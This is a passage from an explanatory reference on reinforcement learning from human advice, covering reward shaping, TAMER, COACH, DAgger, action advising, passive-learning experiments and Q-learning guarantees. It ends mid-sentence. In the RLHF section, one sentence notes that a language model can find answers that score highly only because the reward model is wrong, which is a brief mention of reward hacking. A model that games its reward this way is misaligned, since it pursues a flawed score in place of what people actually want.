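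The potential lowers both values by 0.5, so finishing is still worth 1.10 more. When action values are stored in a table, potential-based rewards have the same effect on learning as raising each starting value by the potential of its state. They can therefore speed up or slow down learning, but they don't change the task.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other reward added to transitions may make the best policy worse unless the designer knows more about the task. Ordinary praise is unlikely to have the required form, because the trainer would have to take back 0.5 when the robot finished the job, when most people would want to congratulate it.

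### Whether silence is approval

A trainer who gives no advice may be satisfied, unsure or looking at something else. The agent can learn from silence only if silence is more likely after some actions than after others. Suppose a trainer stays silent after 60 per cent of good actions and 20 per cent of bad ones. An agent that gave an action a 50 per cent chance of being good should raise that to 75 per cent if the trainer stays silent. The cleaning robot's trainer speaks with probability L whatever the robot was about to do, so the robot can learn nothing from the trainer's silence.

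Torrey and Taylor would like a different kind of trainer, one that saves its advice for mistakes. If such a trainer caught every mistake and spoke at no other time, each silence would mean that the robot had chosen correctly. A robot that knew this could learn from every step while receiving very little advice. A low advice rate therefore doesn't always mean that the trainer provides little information.

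Cederborg and colleagues tested how an agent should interpret a trainer's silence. They had 26 people watch recorded Pac-Man games and press one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. On average, these trainers stayed silent 30 per cent of the time. Agents that learned the game with the help of these labels did better when they counted silence as "good", even when the trainers had heard in advance that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better.

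A further comparison casts doubt on the conclusion that people are quiet when they are content. An agent that counted every recorded action as good did better than one that counted every action as bad. The experimenters had played the recorded games themselves, so the moves were much better than random. Counting silence as praise steered the agent towards those moves, whatever the silent person had meant.

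Knox and Stone treat silence cautiously in TAMER, their method for training agents by human reward alone. The agent learns nothing when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may not be paying attention or may have left satisfied. SABL, a method from other researchers, estimates how often a particular trainer gives praise or criticism and can use that estimate to interpret silence.

### Trainers who supply the whole reward

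In TAMER, the agent learns to predict how strongly the person will approve of each action in each state, and takes the action with the highest prediction. It never receives the environment reward. It also doesn't add up future approval, because Knox and Stone assume the person has already considered the long-term effects. They describe the prediction problem as supervised learning, with the person's signals as the labels.

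In TAMER, therefore, the trainer does turn much of the learning into supervised learning, though for a different reason from the one Cruz and colleagues give. The agent learns only from the person's signal, and this would be true even if the person spoke once a minute. But the labels are scores, so the agent still has to try actions to find out what the person thinks of them.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average, while a version of SARSA that Knox and Stone tried reached only about 30 after hundreds of games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Other programs, which used the game's own score to search for good policies, cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. A TAMER agent can't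 make that kind of progress once its trainer has stopped, because it has no access to the score.

People's approval also doesn't behave like an ordinary reward, which gives the same number for the same move. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells. On its third walk the dog always took a safe but roundabout route, and people rated the first step by whether the dog had improved. Those who had watched it cross the forbidden cells on both earlier walks rated the step at 9.8 on average, on a scale from −50 to 50. Those who had already seen it take the roundabout route twice rated the same step at −18.3, and those who had seen it take the best route rated it at −10.8.

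MacGlashan and colleagues built a method called COACH around this finding. It treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the total future reward the agent can expect from state s if it keeps behaving as it does now. Suppose three actions are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the agent nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about 0.3 and deserves praise. Once the agent nearly always takes the best one, the same action has an advantage of about −0.4 and deserves criticism. COACH makes praised actions more likely and criticised ones less likely, and the trainer doesn't need to keep praising a skill the agent has already learned. One of the researchers trained a small wheeled robot on five behaviours. It learned all five with COACH, each in under two minutes, and three with TAMER.

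Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, also takes its reward from people. In the usual version, people compare two answers and choose the better one. A reward model, which gives every answer a score r, learns to predict these choices, often with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The language model then learns by reinforcement to produce answers with high scores. Najar and Chetouani classify such comparisons as evaluative feedback, because people judge finished behaviour. Unlike "right" and "wrong" labels in a game that already has a score, these judgements determine what the language model is trained to achieve. It can then find answers that score higher than any a person has seen, including some that score well only because the reward model is wrong.

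### A test for guidance

A trainer's advice counts as guidance if it changes what the agent tries without changing how success is measured. To test this, we can compare the best policy under the rewards the agent learns from, with and without the trainer. If the trainer can't change which policy is best, the advice is guidance. This is a better test than the timing of a message, which doesn't show whether the trainer is helping the agent reach a goal or choosing the goal.

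| What the trainer does | Changes the best policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces or narrows the agent's choice of action | No | Guidance |
| Labels actions, as in Griffith's method | No | Guidance |
| Adds potential-based rewards | No | Guidance |
| Adds ordinary praise to the environment reward | Possibly | May change the goal |
| Supplies the whole reward, as in TAMER, COACH or learning from human preferences | There is no other reward to compare with | Sets the goal |

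The test also applies to less obvious kinds of help, such as changes to the agent's learning settings, which Bignold and colleagues include. A trainer who raises the rate of random exploration passes the test, but one who lowers the discount factor may not. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth 0.35, more than an immediate reward of 0.2. With a factor of 0.8, it is worth only 0.11, less than the immediate reward.

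Whether the feedback in TAMER counts as guidance depends on whose measure of success is used. Knox and Stone told people to train for the highest possible game score and judged the agents by that score, so for the experimenters, the trainers were guiding an agent towards a fixed goal. But the agent's only goal was the trainer's approval, and a trainer who preferred a different style of play could have taught it that instead. With language models, there is often no separate score for checking the trainers, because people's preferences are the only measure available.

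The test is also too lenient on trainers who never stop intervening. Griffith's labels don't change the environment reward, but enough of them can outweigh whatever the agent learns from it. A trainer who picks nearly every action for the cleaning robot also passes, even if their habit of moving the cup first keeps the robot on the longer route.

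## Where guidance ends and imitation begins

Advice can determine an agent's actions, and the agent then learns from the consequences. It can also enter the agent's update rule, so that the agent learns to agree with the trainer whatever the consequences. The cleaning robot's advice doesn't enter its update rule as a target, even at L = 1. Other methods train an agent towards a mixture of reward and agreement, or towards agreement alone. Any of these methods can use frequent or rare advice.

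### A copy of the teacher that only suggests actions

An agent can contain a supervised learner and still learn its task from reward. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021), in *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built one to get more out of an advice budget. A student that plays Atari games from the screen rarely sees exactly the same image twice, so it can't look up old advice in a table. It may waste its budget on situations much like ones it has already asked about. This student learns to predict the teacher's advice instead:

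1. For the first 10,000 of its 3 million steps, the student asks the teacher, a program already trained on the game, and does what the teacher advises. It stores each screen with the advice.
2. A separate neural network trains on these pairs as labels, by the usual supervised rule of reducing −log p(a\*|s).
3. Later, when the student is about to explore, this network may replace the exploratory action with its guess at the teacher's advice. It can do so in only about half of the episodes, and only on screens that resemble the stored ones.
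4. To judge the resemblance, the student runs the network 100 times on the same screen, each time with a random fifth or so of its units switched off. If the outputs barely vary, the screen counts as familiar.
5. The student updates its action values from the environment reward, by ordinary Q-learning with a neural network.

Imitation happens in step 2, but the imitating network only takes over the trainer's job of suggesting actions. İlhan and colleagues compared this student with one that used each piece of advice once and one that had no advice, with three runs of each:

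| Game | Score without advice | Score with advice used once | Score with imitated advice | Imitated actions | Share matching the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 1,022 | 1,096 | 1,113 | 67,000 | 54% |
| Freeway | 26.9 | 30.4 | 31.3 | 105,000 | 85% |
| Pong | −2.8 | 6.7 | 13.4 | 73,000 | 68% |

In Pong, nearly a third of the imitated actions differed from what the teacher would have advised, yet the student scored twice as much as the one that used each piece of advice only once. Some of those actions may have been just as good, and the student could learn from the reward which ones were worse. The scores measure the students' own play, because the researchers switched off advice and exploration during evaluation. The pole-balancing experiment by Nguyen and colleagues lacked such a check.

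The three researchers restricted the imitating network to exploratory steps because they feared that overriding the student's own choices would leave its wrong values uncorrected. In a follow-up, *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021), they lifted the restriction, and the network chose 5 to 18 per cent of all actions over 5 million steps. The harm they feared didn't appear at these rates. The average score in the game Q\*bert rose from 2,359 to 3,764, and scores in the other four games changed little.

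Their best students also outscored their teachers in three of the five games. In Seaquest, for example, the student scored 8,614 points and the teacher 8,178. A pure imitator has no systematic way to outscore its teacher. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because in Freeway, one of the three games, even students without advice beat the teacher.

### Agreement as part of the target

In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), Hester, Vecerik and colleagues include the trainer's choices in the learning update. Their demonstrations are recordings of someone playing, but advice stored as state-action pairs can serve the same purpose. In *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018), the agent requests demonstrations while it learns.

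Training starts before the agent has acted at all. The agent draws batches from the recordings and adjusts its network to reduce a sum of four losses, a loss being a number that training tries to make small. Two of them measure errors in the action values, over one step and over several steps, as in ordinary Q-learning. One discourages large weights in the network, so that it doesn't overfit a small set of recordings. The remaining one is supervised:

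loss = max over a of [ Q(s, a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, a\*)

Here a\* is the demonstrator's action, and m(a) is zero for that action and a fixed positive margin for every other action. The loss reaches zero only when a\* scores higher than every other action by at least that margin. The agent then starts to play and mixes its own experience with the recordings, which it keeps permanently. It applies the supervised loss only to the recordings.

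Suppose the cleaning robot is at home with the sponge, the demonstrator went right, and the margin is 0.1. The robot correctly estimates that going right is worth 0.18 and going left 0.15. The loss is still 0.15 + 0.1 − 0.18 = 0.07, so training pushes the values apart until the gap is 0.1. The reward-based losses pull them back towards the true gap of 0.03. Where they settle depends on how the designer weights the losses.

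This loss fixes a weakness of advice that only selects actions. Such advice left the cleaning robot with random values for the actions its trainer never picked. If going left started with a random value of 0.7, the supervised loss would be 0.62, and training would lower the value of going left without the robot ever trying it. Hester and colleagues describe the supervised loss as critical for the early training to have any effect. But the loss also lowers the value of an untried action that is better than the demonstrator's.

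### Two actions and a weight on agreement

The following example, which is this reference's own, shows how a term for agreement can change what an agent ends up doing. A trainer recommends action a, worth 0.6. Another action, b, is worth 0.8. The agent picks a with probability p and maximises its expected reward plus λ times log p, where λ is the weight on agreeing with the trainer:

0.6p + 0.8(1 − p) + λ log p

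Raising p slightly lowers reward by 0.2 and raises agreement by λ/p, both per unit of p. The two balance at p = λ/0.2, so the agent picks b with probability 1 − λ/0.2 if λ is at most 0.2.

| Weight λ | Chance of picking b | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 0.20 or more | 0% | 0.60 |

From 0.2 upward, the agent keeps choosing the worse action, a, because its objective rewards agreement. More experience doesn't change this, since the agent in this example may already have exact values for both actions.

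Suppose the same trainer only selects actions. The agent keeps a table, learns at a rate of 0.3 and explores with ε = 0.1. It has learned that a is worth 0.6, but its value for b starts at zero. At L = 0.9 it tries b about once in 200 steps. After four tries, which take about 800 steps on average, its value for b reaches 0.61 and it prefers b whenever it chooses for itself. If the trainer then leaves, the agent picks b 95 per cent of the time. b stays undiscovered only at L = 1.

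If the agent's learning includes a term for agreement with the trainer, the advice rate L can matter in the way Cruz and colleagues feared. When the agent adds the term only at steps where the trainer advises, the term's average weight is L × λ. With λ at 0.4, the agent picks b 80 per cent of the time at L = 0.1 and half the time at L = 0.25. From L = 0.5 upward it never picks b and becomes a copy of its trainer. With λ below 0.2, no advice rate has this effect. If the agent instead averages the term over all the advice it has stored, the weight does not depend on the advice rate.

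### Practice mixed with critiques

Judah, Roy and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, let the environment reward set the weight on agreement. Their agent commands five soldiers against five enemies in the strategy game Wargus. Between periods of practice, a user watches a recorded battle, scrolls back and forth, and marks any available action as good or bad. The agent then looks for a policy that maximises

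w × (estimated reward from practice) − (1 − w) × (disagreement with the critiques)

At w = 1 the agent learns purely by reinforcement, and at w = 0 purely by supervised learning. After each practice period, it tries 11 values of w from 0 to 1 and keeps the one whose policy earns the most reward. If w were fixed, every new critique would shift the balance towards imitation, because the disagreement is a sum over all the critiques, while the estimated reward is an average over battles.

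Users rarely mark every acceptable action, so Judah and colleagues treat an unmarked action as having an even chance of being acceptable. Reducing disagreement then means maximising the sum, over the marked states, of

log(1 + P(good) − P(bad))

where P(good) and P(bad) are the probabilities that the policy picks an action marked good or bad. This is gentler than log p, which falls without limit as the agent abandons the recommended action. In the two-action example, with a marked good and b unmarked, an agent that gives this term a weight of 0.2 or less always picks b. The worse action is locked in only from 0.4 upward.

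The researchers ran a live study with ten people, and then tested the method in simulations that reused the critiques of four of them. In the simulations, the score is the number of hit points the winning side has left, and it is negative if the agent's side lost:

| Critiques | Map | Best score without practice | Best score after 100 practice episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −231 | −79 |
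| 33 | 1 | 160 | 161 |
| 115 | 1 | −96 | 93 |
| None | 2 | −211 | −34 |
| 36 | 2 | 21 | 88 |
| 91 | 2 | 64 | 119 |

Practice corrected the losing policy produced by one user's 115 critiques, but added almost nothing for another user, whose 33 critiques already worked very well. These results slightly overstate the benefit of practice because they use the best policy found up to that point, so later failures don't count. Even so, practice alone reached only −7 and 12 on the two maps after 500 episodes.

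In the live study, however, nine of the ten people got a purely supervised agent to a score of at least 50, and only six got the combined agent that far. Each person trained the supervised agent for 30 minutes and the combined one for 60, including the practice. Most gave the supervised agent nearly twice as much advice, because they saw the effect almost immediately. With the combined agent, they had to wait several minutes for each practice period, and some found that the new policy seemed to ignore what they had taught it. Each practice period also covered only 10 new battles. So the study shows that a supervised learner can do better when people's time is short, but not that reward is useless once critiques are available.

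### Labels for the states the agent reaches

In some methods the reward plays no part at all. The simplest way to imitate is to record the trainer doing the task and fit a policy to the recording, but this gives the learner no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, addressed this with a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

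1. The trainer performs the task. The learner stores each state with the trainer's action and trains a policy to predict the action from the state.
2. The learner performs the task with its own policy.
3. For every state the learner reached, the trainer names the action it would have taken there.
4. The learner adds these labels to the old ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and at the end the learner keeps the policy that does best on a validation test.

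The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes DAgger as a reduction to "supervised learning with interaction". The trainer interacts a great deal but picks none of the actions after the first round, so in this reference's terms the advice rate is 1 and obedience is 0. With the cleaning robot at L = 1, the trainer picks nearly all the actions, yet the robot still learns from reward. The number of actions the trainer picks therefore can't be what makes learning supervised. The number of labels can't be either, because DAgger would still be supervised learning if the trainer labelled only one state in ten.

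Ross and colleagues proved that training on the states the learner itself reaches can limit the damage from its mistakes. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss of at most 1, and a policy fitted to recordings errs in a fraction ε of the trainer's states. One early mistake can take the learner somewhere the trainer never went, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. The extra loss can therefore grow as T²ε. If ε is instead the error rate in the learner's own states, the extra loss is at most uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add if the trainer takes over immediately afterwards. With 100 steps, an error rate of 1 per cent and u = 2, the limits are 100 and 2. DAgger comes within a constant of the smaller limit if it runs for enough rounds. The advantage disappears when one mistake can ruin the whole attempt, because u can then be as large as T.

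In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person supplied the correct steering, with about 1,000 labels per lap. A policy trained only on the person's own laps kept falling off the track, and more laps did not help because they were all so similar. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the trainer was a planning program, and the policy trained on its recordings often got stuck against obstacles. The program always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings contained no examples of getting free.

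Ross and colleagues also let the trainer keep partial control in later rounds of Mario. Mario travelled slightly further when the trainer's share of the steps halved each round than when the trainer handed over completely after the first round (3,030 against 2,980). When the trainer's share fell by only a tenth each round, learning was much slower. A trainer who acts too often can therefore hold back a supervised learner too, so this effect is a poor reason to think that frequent intervention turns reinforcement learning into supervised learning.

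DAgger cannot improve on a mediocre trainer. If the cleaning robot's trainer always moves the cup before cleaning, the robot gets that label every time it is in the start state. It might clean the free side first by accident and finish in 15 actions, but its update would not use the fact that this route earned 0.86 instead of 0.81.

### Imitating only the attempts that worked

There is a serious objection to drawing a line between the two kinds of learning at all. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, treat reinforcement learning as a search for good data combined with imitation of it. The resemblance is easiest to see in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of storing action values. Here are the two updates, as *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) gives them for language models,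 with y standing for a whole attempt at a task x:

- supervised learning follows the gradient of log p(y\*|x), where y\* is an expert's attempt
- reinforcement learning follows the gradient of log p(y|x), multiplied by the reward, where y is the learner's own attempt

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the second update raises the probability of successful attempts and ignores failed ones. This is the same as supervised learning on the learner's own fresh successes.

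The match becomes looser when the attempts are old or come from someone else. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, build on earlier work to show what still holds. Let p₀ be the policy that produced the attempts and p the one in training. The expected reward of p is an average over the old attempts, with each one weighted by how much likelier it has become:

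J = average of [ p(y) / p₀(y) ] × R(y)

This requires p₀ to have had some chance of producing everything that p can produce. For any positive number z, z is at least 1 + log z. Putting the ratio in place of z gives

J ≥ average of R(y) × log p(y) + a constant

When rewards are 0 or 1, failed attempts add nothing to the average, which leaves the supervised objective on the successful attempts. Imitating those attempts therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

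Their own small example shows how far this gets. A learner can pull one of two levers. The right one always pays 1, and the left one pays 1 half the time. The old policy pulled each equally often, so its successes contain twice as many right pulls as left ones. A learner that imitates them pulls right two thirds of the time and earns 5/6 on average, when it could earn 1. The values of the bound here are this reference's own calculation:

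| Chance of pulling right | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2/3 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.00 | minus infinity |

The bound equals the real reward at the old policy. It peaks at two thirds and then falls while the real reward keeps rising, because a learner that never pulls left gives no probability to the left pulls that succeeded. The learner has also discarded the failures, which were the only evidence against the left lever.

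It can get that evidence back by pulling the levers again with its new policy and imitating the new successes. Each round doubles the odds in favour of the right lever, from even to 2 to 1, then 4 to 1, and after five rounds it pulls right 97 per cent of the time. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) likewise argues that a language model trained without failures tends to stay near its data, which limits its progress until it gathers more.

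Qin and Springenberg also have a remedy that needs no new attempts. They give an old success more weight as the learner becomes more likely to produce it. In the lever example, the learner ends up pulling right every time. A language model they trained this way on 1,000 worked solutions solved 66.7 per cent of 30 competition problems, against 56.7 per cent for plain imitation, a difference of only three problems.

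Such weights are risky because they favour whatever the learner is already likely to produce. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied a related scheme with 10,000 training examples. It raised one model's average on mathematics tests from 12.6 to 27.8, well above the 16.7 from plain imitation, but lowered another model's average on medical tests from 31.4 to 29.2. They attribute the instability to the model drifting from its starting point as it concentrates on a shrinking part of the data.

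The objection shows that labels and rewards can't be strictly divided. The more the reward affects what an agent learns to repeat, the less the agent is learning by imitation. In DAgger the reward has no effect. In filtered imitation it determines which attempts to keep, and in the cleaning robot's SARSA it affects every update.

Even so, frequent advice does not by itself make learning supervised, because the advice rate doesn't measure whether the update takes outcomes into account. Suppose the cleaning robot gets advice at every step (L = 1) and afterwards imitates only its successful episodes. It then discards advice that ended in failure but keeps the longer route, which succeeds. A stricter filter that kept only episodes worth at least 0.85 would reject the longer route, but it would also leave the robot with nothing to imitate, because at L = 1 this trainer never lets it clean the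 free side first. A low advice rate helps here by producing attempts that differ from the trainer's, but only if the update takes into account how those attempts turned out.

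## Why the agent needs experience of its own

The strongest reason to keep advice sparse is that the agent needs to try actions the trainer wouldn't choose. Researchers use the term coverage for how many of a task's states and actions appear in the experience an agent learns from. A trainer who always names a good action keeps coverage low. The agent never sees what the other actions lead to, so it has no evidence about their value. It also never reaches the states that follow a mistake, so it can't learn to recover from one.

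Suppose the cleaning robot has always followed perfect advice, and on its first day alone it carries the sponge to the side where the cup stands. One move would correct the mistake, but the robot has never been in this state, so its table holds only random starting values for it.

The problem is worse for a neural network, which doesn't store each action's value separately. Many values depend on the same weights, so training on the advised actions also shifts the values of untried actions, and the agent never gets the rewards that would correct them.

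### Two agents and one stream of experience

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) tested how much it matters who chooses the actions. The idea came from a 1963 experiment in which the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled the movements of two young animals. Both animals saw the same things, but only the one that decided where to go developed adequate vision.

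The computer version pairs an active agent with a passive one. Both use Double DQN, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates action values from the screen of an Atari game:

1. The two networks start with different random weights.
2. The active agent plays, and a memory stores its most recent million steps.
3. Both networks train on the same batches from this memory, in the same order and by the same rule.
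4. After every million steps, each agent plays on its own for 500,000 steps, which count only towards its score.

Training lasted 200 million steps per game. The passive agent received every state, action and reward that the active agent learned from; the only difference was that it did not choose the actions.

Across 57 games, the passive agents generally failed to learn adequately from data that was enough for their active partners. Pong was an exception, probably because it has only three actions and in many states none of them does lasting harm. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in an average of over 75 per cent of the states the active agent had experienced, across all the games. Their value estimates were similar for the actions the active agent usually took and less similar for the others. In about 12 games, the passive agent greatly overestimated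 some values, and these errors grew during training.

An active agent that overrates an action tends to correct the error by taking the action, receiving less reward than it expected and lowering its estimate of the action's value. A passive agent that makes the same error has to wait for its partner to try the action, and the partner may have no reason to.

The forked version of the experiment starts with an agent that already plays well. Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent normally for part of the usual time and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data. So at first the copy was learning from its own policy's behaviour, but its play still quickly got worse in all but the easiest games. When the copy trained instead on a frozen memory of play by many slightly different policies, it got worse in a similar way, but more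 slowly.

### Why the passive agent falls behind

One possible cause of the gap in scores was bootstrapping, in which the agent uses its own estimate of the next state's value in each update. An overestimate in one state can then spread to others. To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues had the passive agent use the active agent's estimates in its updates. The overestimation disappeared, but most of the gap remained.

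One variant of the forked experiment removed bootstrapping completely. The copy learned by supervised regression to predict the total reward that had followed each action. Its predictions became accurate on the data, yet its play collapsed. Networks that began this training with fresh weights never played better than chance. Switching the copy to SARSA, the cleaning robot's method, did not prevent the collapse either.

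Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) repeated the forked experiment in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*. Performance again fell even without Q-learning's bootstrapping, but on most games it fell less than it did with bootstrapping. Bootstrapping may therefore cause more of the drop than the first experiments suggested, though it can't be the only cause.

The remaining suspects are the narrow data and the network that has to generalise from them. Ostrovski and colleagues varied both:

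| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| The active agent takes more random actions | It reaches a larger share of the active agent's score |
| The game sometimes repeats the previous action | No substantial change |
| The passive agent draws on a larger memory | It falls behind more slowly |
| It makes more updates on the same data | It does worse |
| Both networks are wider (small control tasks) | The gap tends to shrink |
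| Both networks are deeper (small control tasks) | The gap tends to grow |
| It trains only the last layer and shares the others | It matches the active agent |

The first two changes both add randomness, but only the active agent's random actions add alternative actions to the data. Extra updates make the results worse, so too little training is not the explanation. Narrow data and a flexible network together seem to cause most of the problem, because the network can fit the recorded actions well while giving unrecorded ones almost any value.

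In another variant, the passive network was trained with supervised learning to reproduce the active network's values for every action. This removed most of the gap, and in some games all of it, so copying worked better than learning from reward on the same stream of states. Cruz and colleagues worry that heavy advice turns reinforcement learning into supervised learning, but a reinforcement learner that chooses none of its actions can end up worse than a supervised one. However, the labels in this variant were much richer than ordinary advice, because they gave a value for every action, while a trainer names only one.

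### How much experience of its own is enough

To see how much the passive agent needed to act, Ostrovski and colleagues let it play too and mixed its experience into its training batches. The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the data was the agent's own, and disappeared when half of it was.

Advised agents are similar because they choose some actions themselves. If the Atari results carried over directly, the cleaning robot would be safe at L = 0.5, where it picks about half its actions, but not at L = 0.9. The Atari results also fit those of İlhan and colleagues, whose imitating network chose less than a fifth of a student's actions and did no visible harm.

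*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) reports a test closer to advice at L = 0.9. The passive agent had a 10 per cent chance of playing each training episode, and the active agent played the rest. Both trained on the same batches from a shared memory. Across 55 Atari games, the passive agent still did significantly worse than the active agent, so a tenth of the experience was too little for it to match the active agent.

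The same study contains evidence that the variety of the data matters, as well as whether the agent produced it. When ten agents shared their experience, each produced only a tenth of the data and typically did worse than an agent trained alone. But they did better than the passive agent, which also produced a tenth of its data but got the rest from one partner. Lin and colleagues think the wider coverage probably helped.

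Another difference is that Lin and colleagues' passive agent played whole episodes, while the cleaning robot's trainer steps in at random moments. At L = 0.9, after its first action, the robot makes two choices of its own in a row about once every eight episodes, and three in a row about once every 83. A trainer who left it alone for one whole episode in ten would give it roughly the same share of choices, but in runs long enough for it to see the consequences of a mistake and try to recover. Two trainers who give advice at the same rate can therefore leave an agent with very different experience of recovering from mistakes.

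The danger is probably smaller for a robot with 46 states and a table of values than the Atari results suggest. Such a robot can't generalise wrongly from one action to another, and it can correct the value of each alternative by trying it a few times. But an expert trainer may increase the danger, because an expert makes few mistakes for the robot to learn from, whereas the active Atari agents started as beginners and made many that their partners could learn from.

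### Later results with other kinds of agent

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts what follows each action. Such an agent improves its policy mostly by practising within these predictions. The weakness may seem surprising, because a task works the same way whoever is acting, so one might expect a world model to learn well from someone else's data.

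On 31 tasks, including simulated walking, object handling and simple games, passive agents mostly did worse than the active agents whose data they used. In a maze, for example, only the active agent reached the goal. The places on its final route had appeared in the data a median of 650 times, compared with 54.5 and 37 for places on the routes of two kinds of passive agent. The passive agents strayed into places where their predictions were poor, so they chose badly and strayed further.

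Passive agents did even worse when trained on data from the later, more skilled half of the active agent's training than on its full history. This finding bears most directly on expert advice, because skilled behaviour left out the mistakes the learner needed to see. Regularly adding about 10 per cent of its own experience restored the passive agent's performance. A version that collected its own data only when its predictions became unreliable needed 5.67 per cent on average.

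But Chen and colleagues also found that when the active agent explored to learn about the environment, passive agents could learn well from its data and generally did better than the active agent. Experience from elsewhere can therefore replace the agent's own if it covers enough. Pure exploration worked poorly on hard tasks, though, because much of it was irrelevant to them. In MinAtar's Space Invaders, passive agents needed no extra data.

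Recent robots that learn by imitation also still struggle in states their training data doesn't cover well. In *Beyond Policy Patches* (2026), a robot succeeded in every trial when a specialist policy took over for the critical part of the task. After the researchers fine-tuned the robot's general policy on 10 recordings of the specialist, it succeeded in 18 of 30 trials. It had copied the specialist's jitter, and its own actions led it into states where the recordings probably had few corrections. This is supervised learning, so it doesn't show how advice affects a reinforcement learner, but the gap in experience is much the same.

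### When Q-learning finds the best policy

Q-learning has a well-known guarantee that doesn't depend on who chooses the actions. With a table, a finite number of states and actions, and bounded rewards, its values converge to those of the best policy with probability 1 if two conditions hold:

- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair of state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

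A learning rate of 1/n at the nth visit meets the second condition, because it shrinks slowly enough to overcome any starting error and fast enough for random noise to average out. The cleaning robot's fixed rate of 0.3 doesn't meet the condition, but this would do little harm to Q-learning in that task, since an action always has the same result in the same state.

Zhan and Taylor (2015), in *Online Transfer Learning in Reinforcement Learning Domains*, applied this guarantee to advice. A finite amount of advice can't break the first condition, because the agent still takes infinitely many steps of its own. Unlimited advice doesn't affect the guarantee either, as long as the agent keeps trying everything. With its usual random exploration, the cleaning robot would still meet the first condition at L = 0.9, but not at L = 1 with a trainer that always gives the same advice.

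SARSA also requires the agent to become greedy in the limit, meaning that it eventually almost always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Advice at any constant rate above zero can break this condition, because the trainer keeps overriding the agent's choice. The cleaning robot's fixed exploration rate breaks it even without a trainer.

This can mislead the agent. For example, action y might earn 0.5, while action x leads to a state where the best choice earns 0.9 but the trainer recommends one that earns 0.2. Ignoring discounting and exploration, SARSA at L = 0.8 values x at 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34 and so ranks y higher, but y is the better choice only until the trainer leaves. Q-learning values x at 0.9 whether or not the trainer is there.

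Zhan and Taylor tested finite advice in two tasks. In the first, Q-learning agents had to walk along a chain of 50 states, losing 1 point per step. In the second, SARSA agents played Pac-Man. Each teacher could advise 1,000 times. The poor teacher recommended the worst action, and in Pac-Man the good and poor teachers spoke only when the student was about to make a mistake:

| Teacher | Chain, final episode | Chain, whole training | Pac-Man, final score | Pac-Man, whole training |
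|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | −54.0 | −29,007 | 3,747 | 341,791 |
| Random | −54.6 | −41,671 | 3,650 | 313,151 |
| Poor | −54.3 | −43,965 | 3,775 | 307,926 |
| None | −54.1 | −42,355 | 3,767 | 318,073 |

The teachers changed how much reward the students collected while learning but had little effect on their final performance. In the chain, 54 steps is about the best possible result for an agent that makes one move in ten at random.

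### The price of rarely trying an action

An agent with a guarantee may still need an impractically long time. Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy and uses Q-learning to estimate every action value to within an error of d. For small d, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of steps it needs grows in proportion to

1 / [ μ × (1 − γ)⁴ × d² ]

Here μ is the fraction of steps on which the rarest state-action pair occurs. If that pair becomes ten times rarer, the bound becomes ten times larger. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) shows that this dependence on μ can't be improved in general, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same dependence for the best current guarantees.

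Advice lowers μ. At L = 0.9, each time the robot visits a state, it is about a tenth as likely to try an action its trainer never recommends as it would be without advice. If reaching a state requires three such actions in a row, the robot gets there about a thousandth as often. At L = 1, μ can fall to zero, and the bound becomes infinite. These figures are rough because a learning agent's policy keeps changing.

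But the bound asks for more than most agents need, because it covers every action, including the hopeless ones. Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning*, analysed a version of Q-learning that subtracts a penalty from the values of rarely tried actions. The penalty shrinks with the square root of the number of tries. To find a policy within d of the best, for small d, this agent needs a number of steps in proportion to

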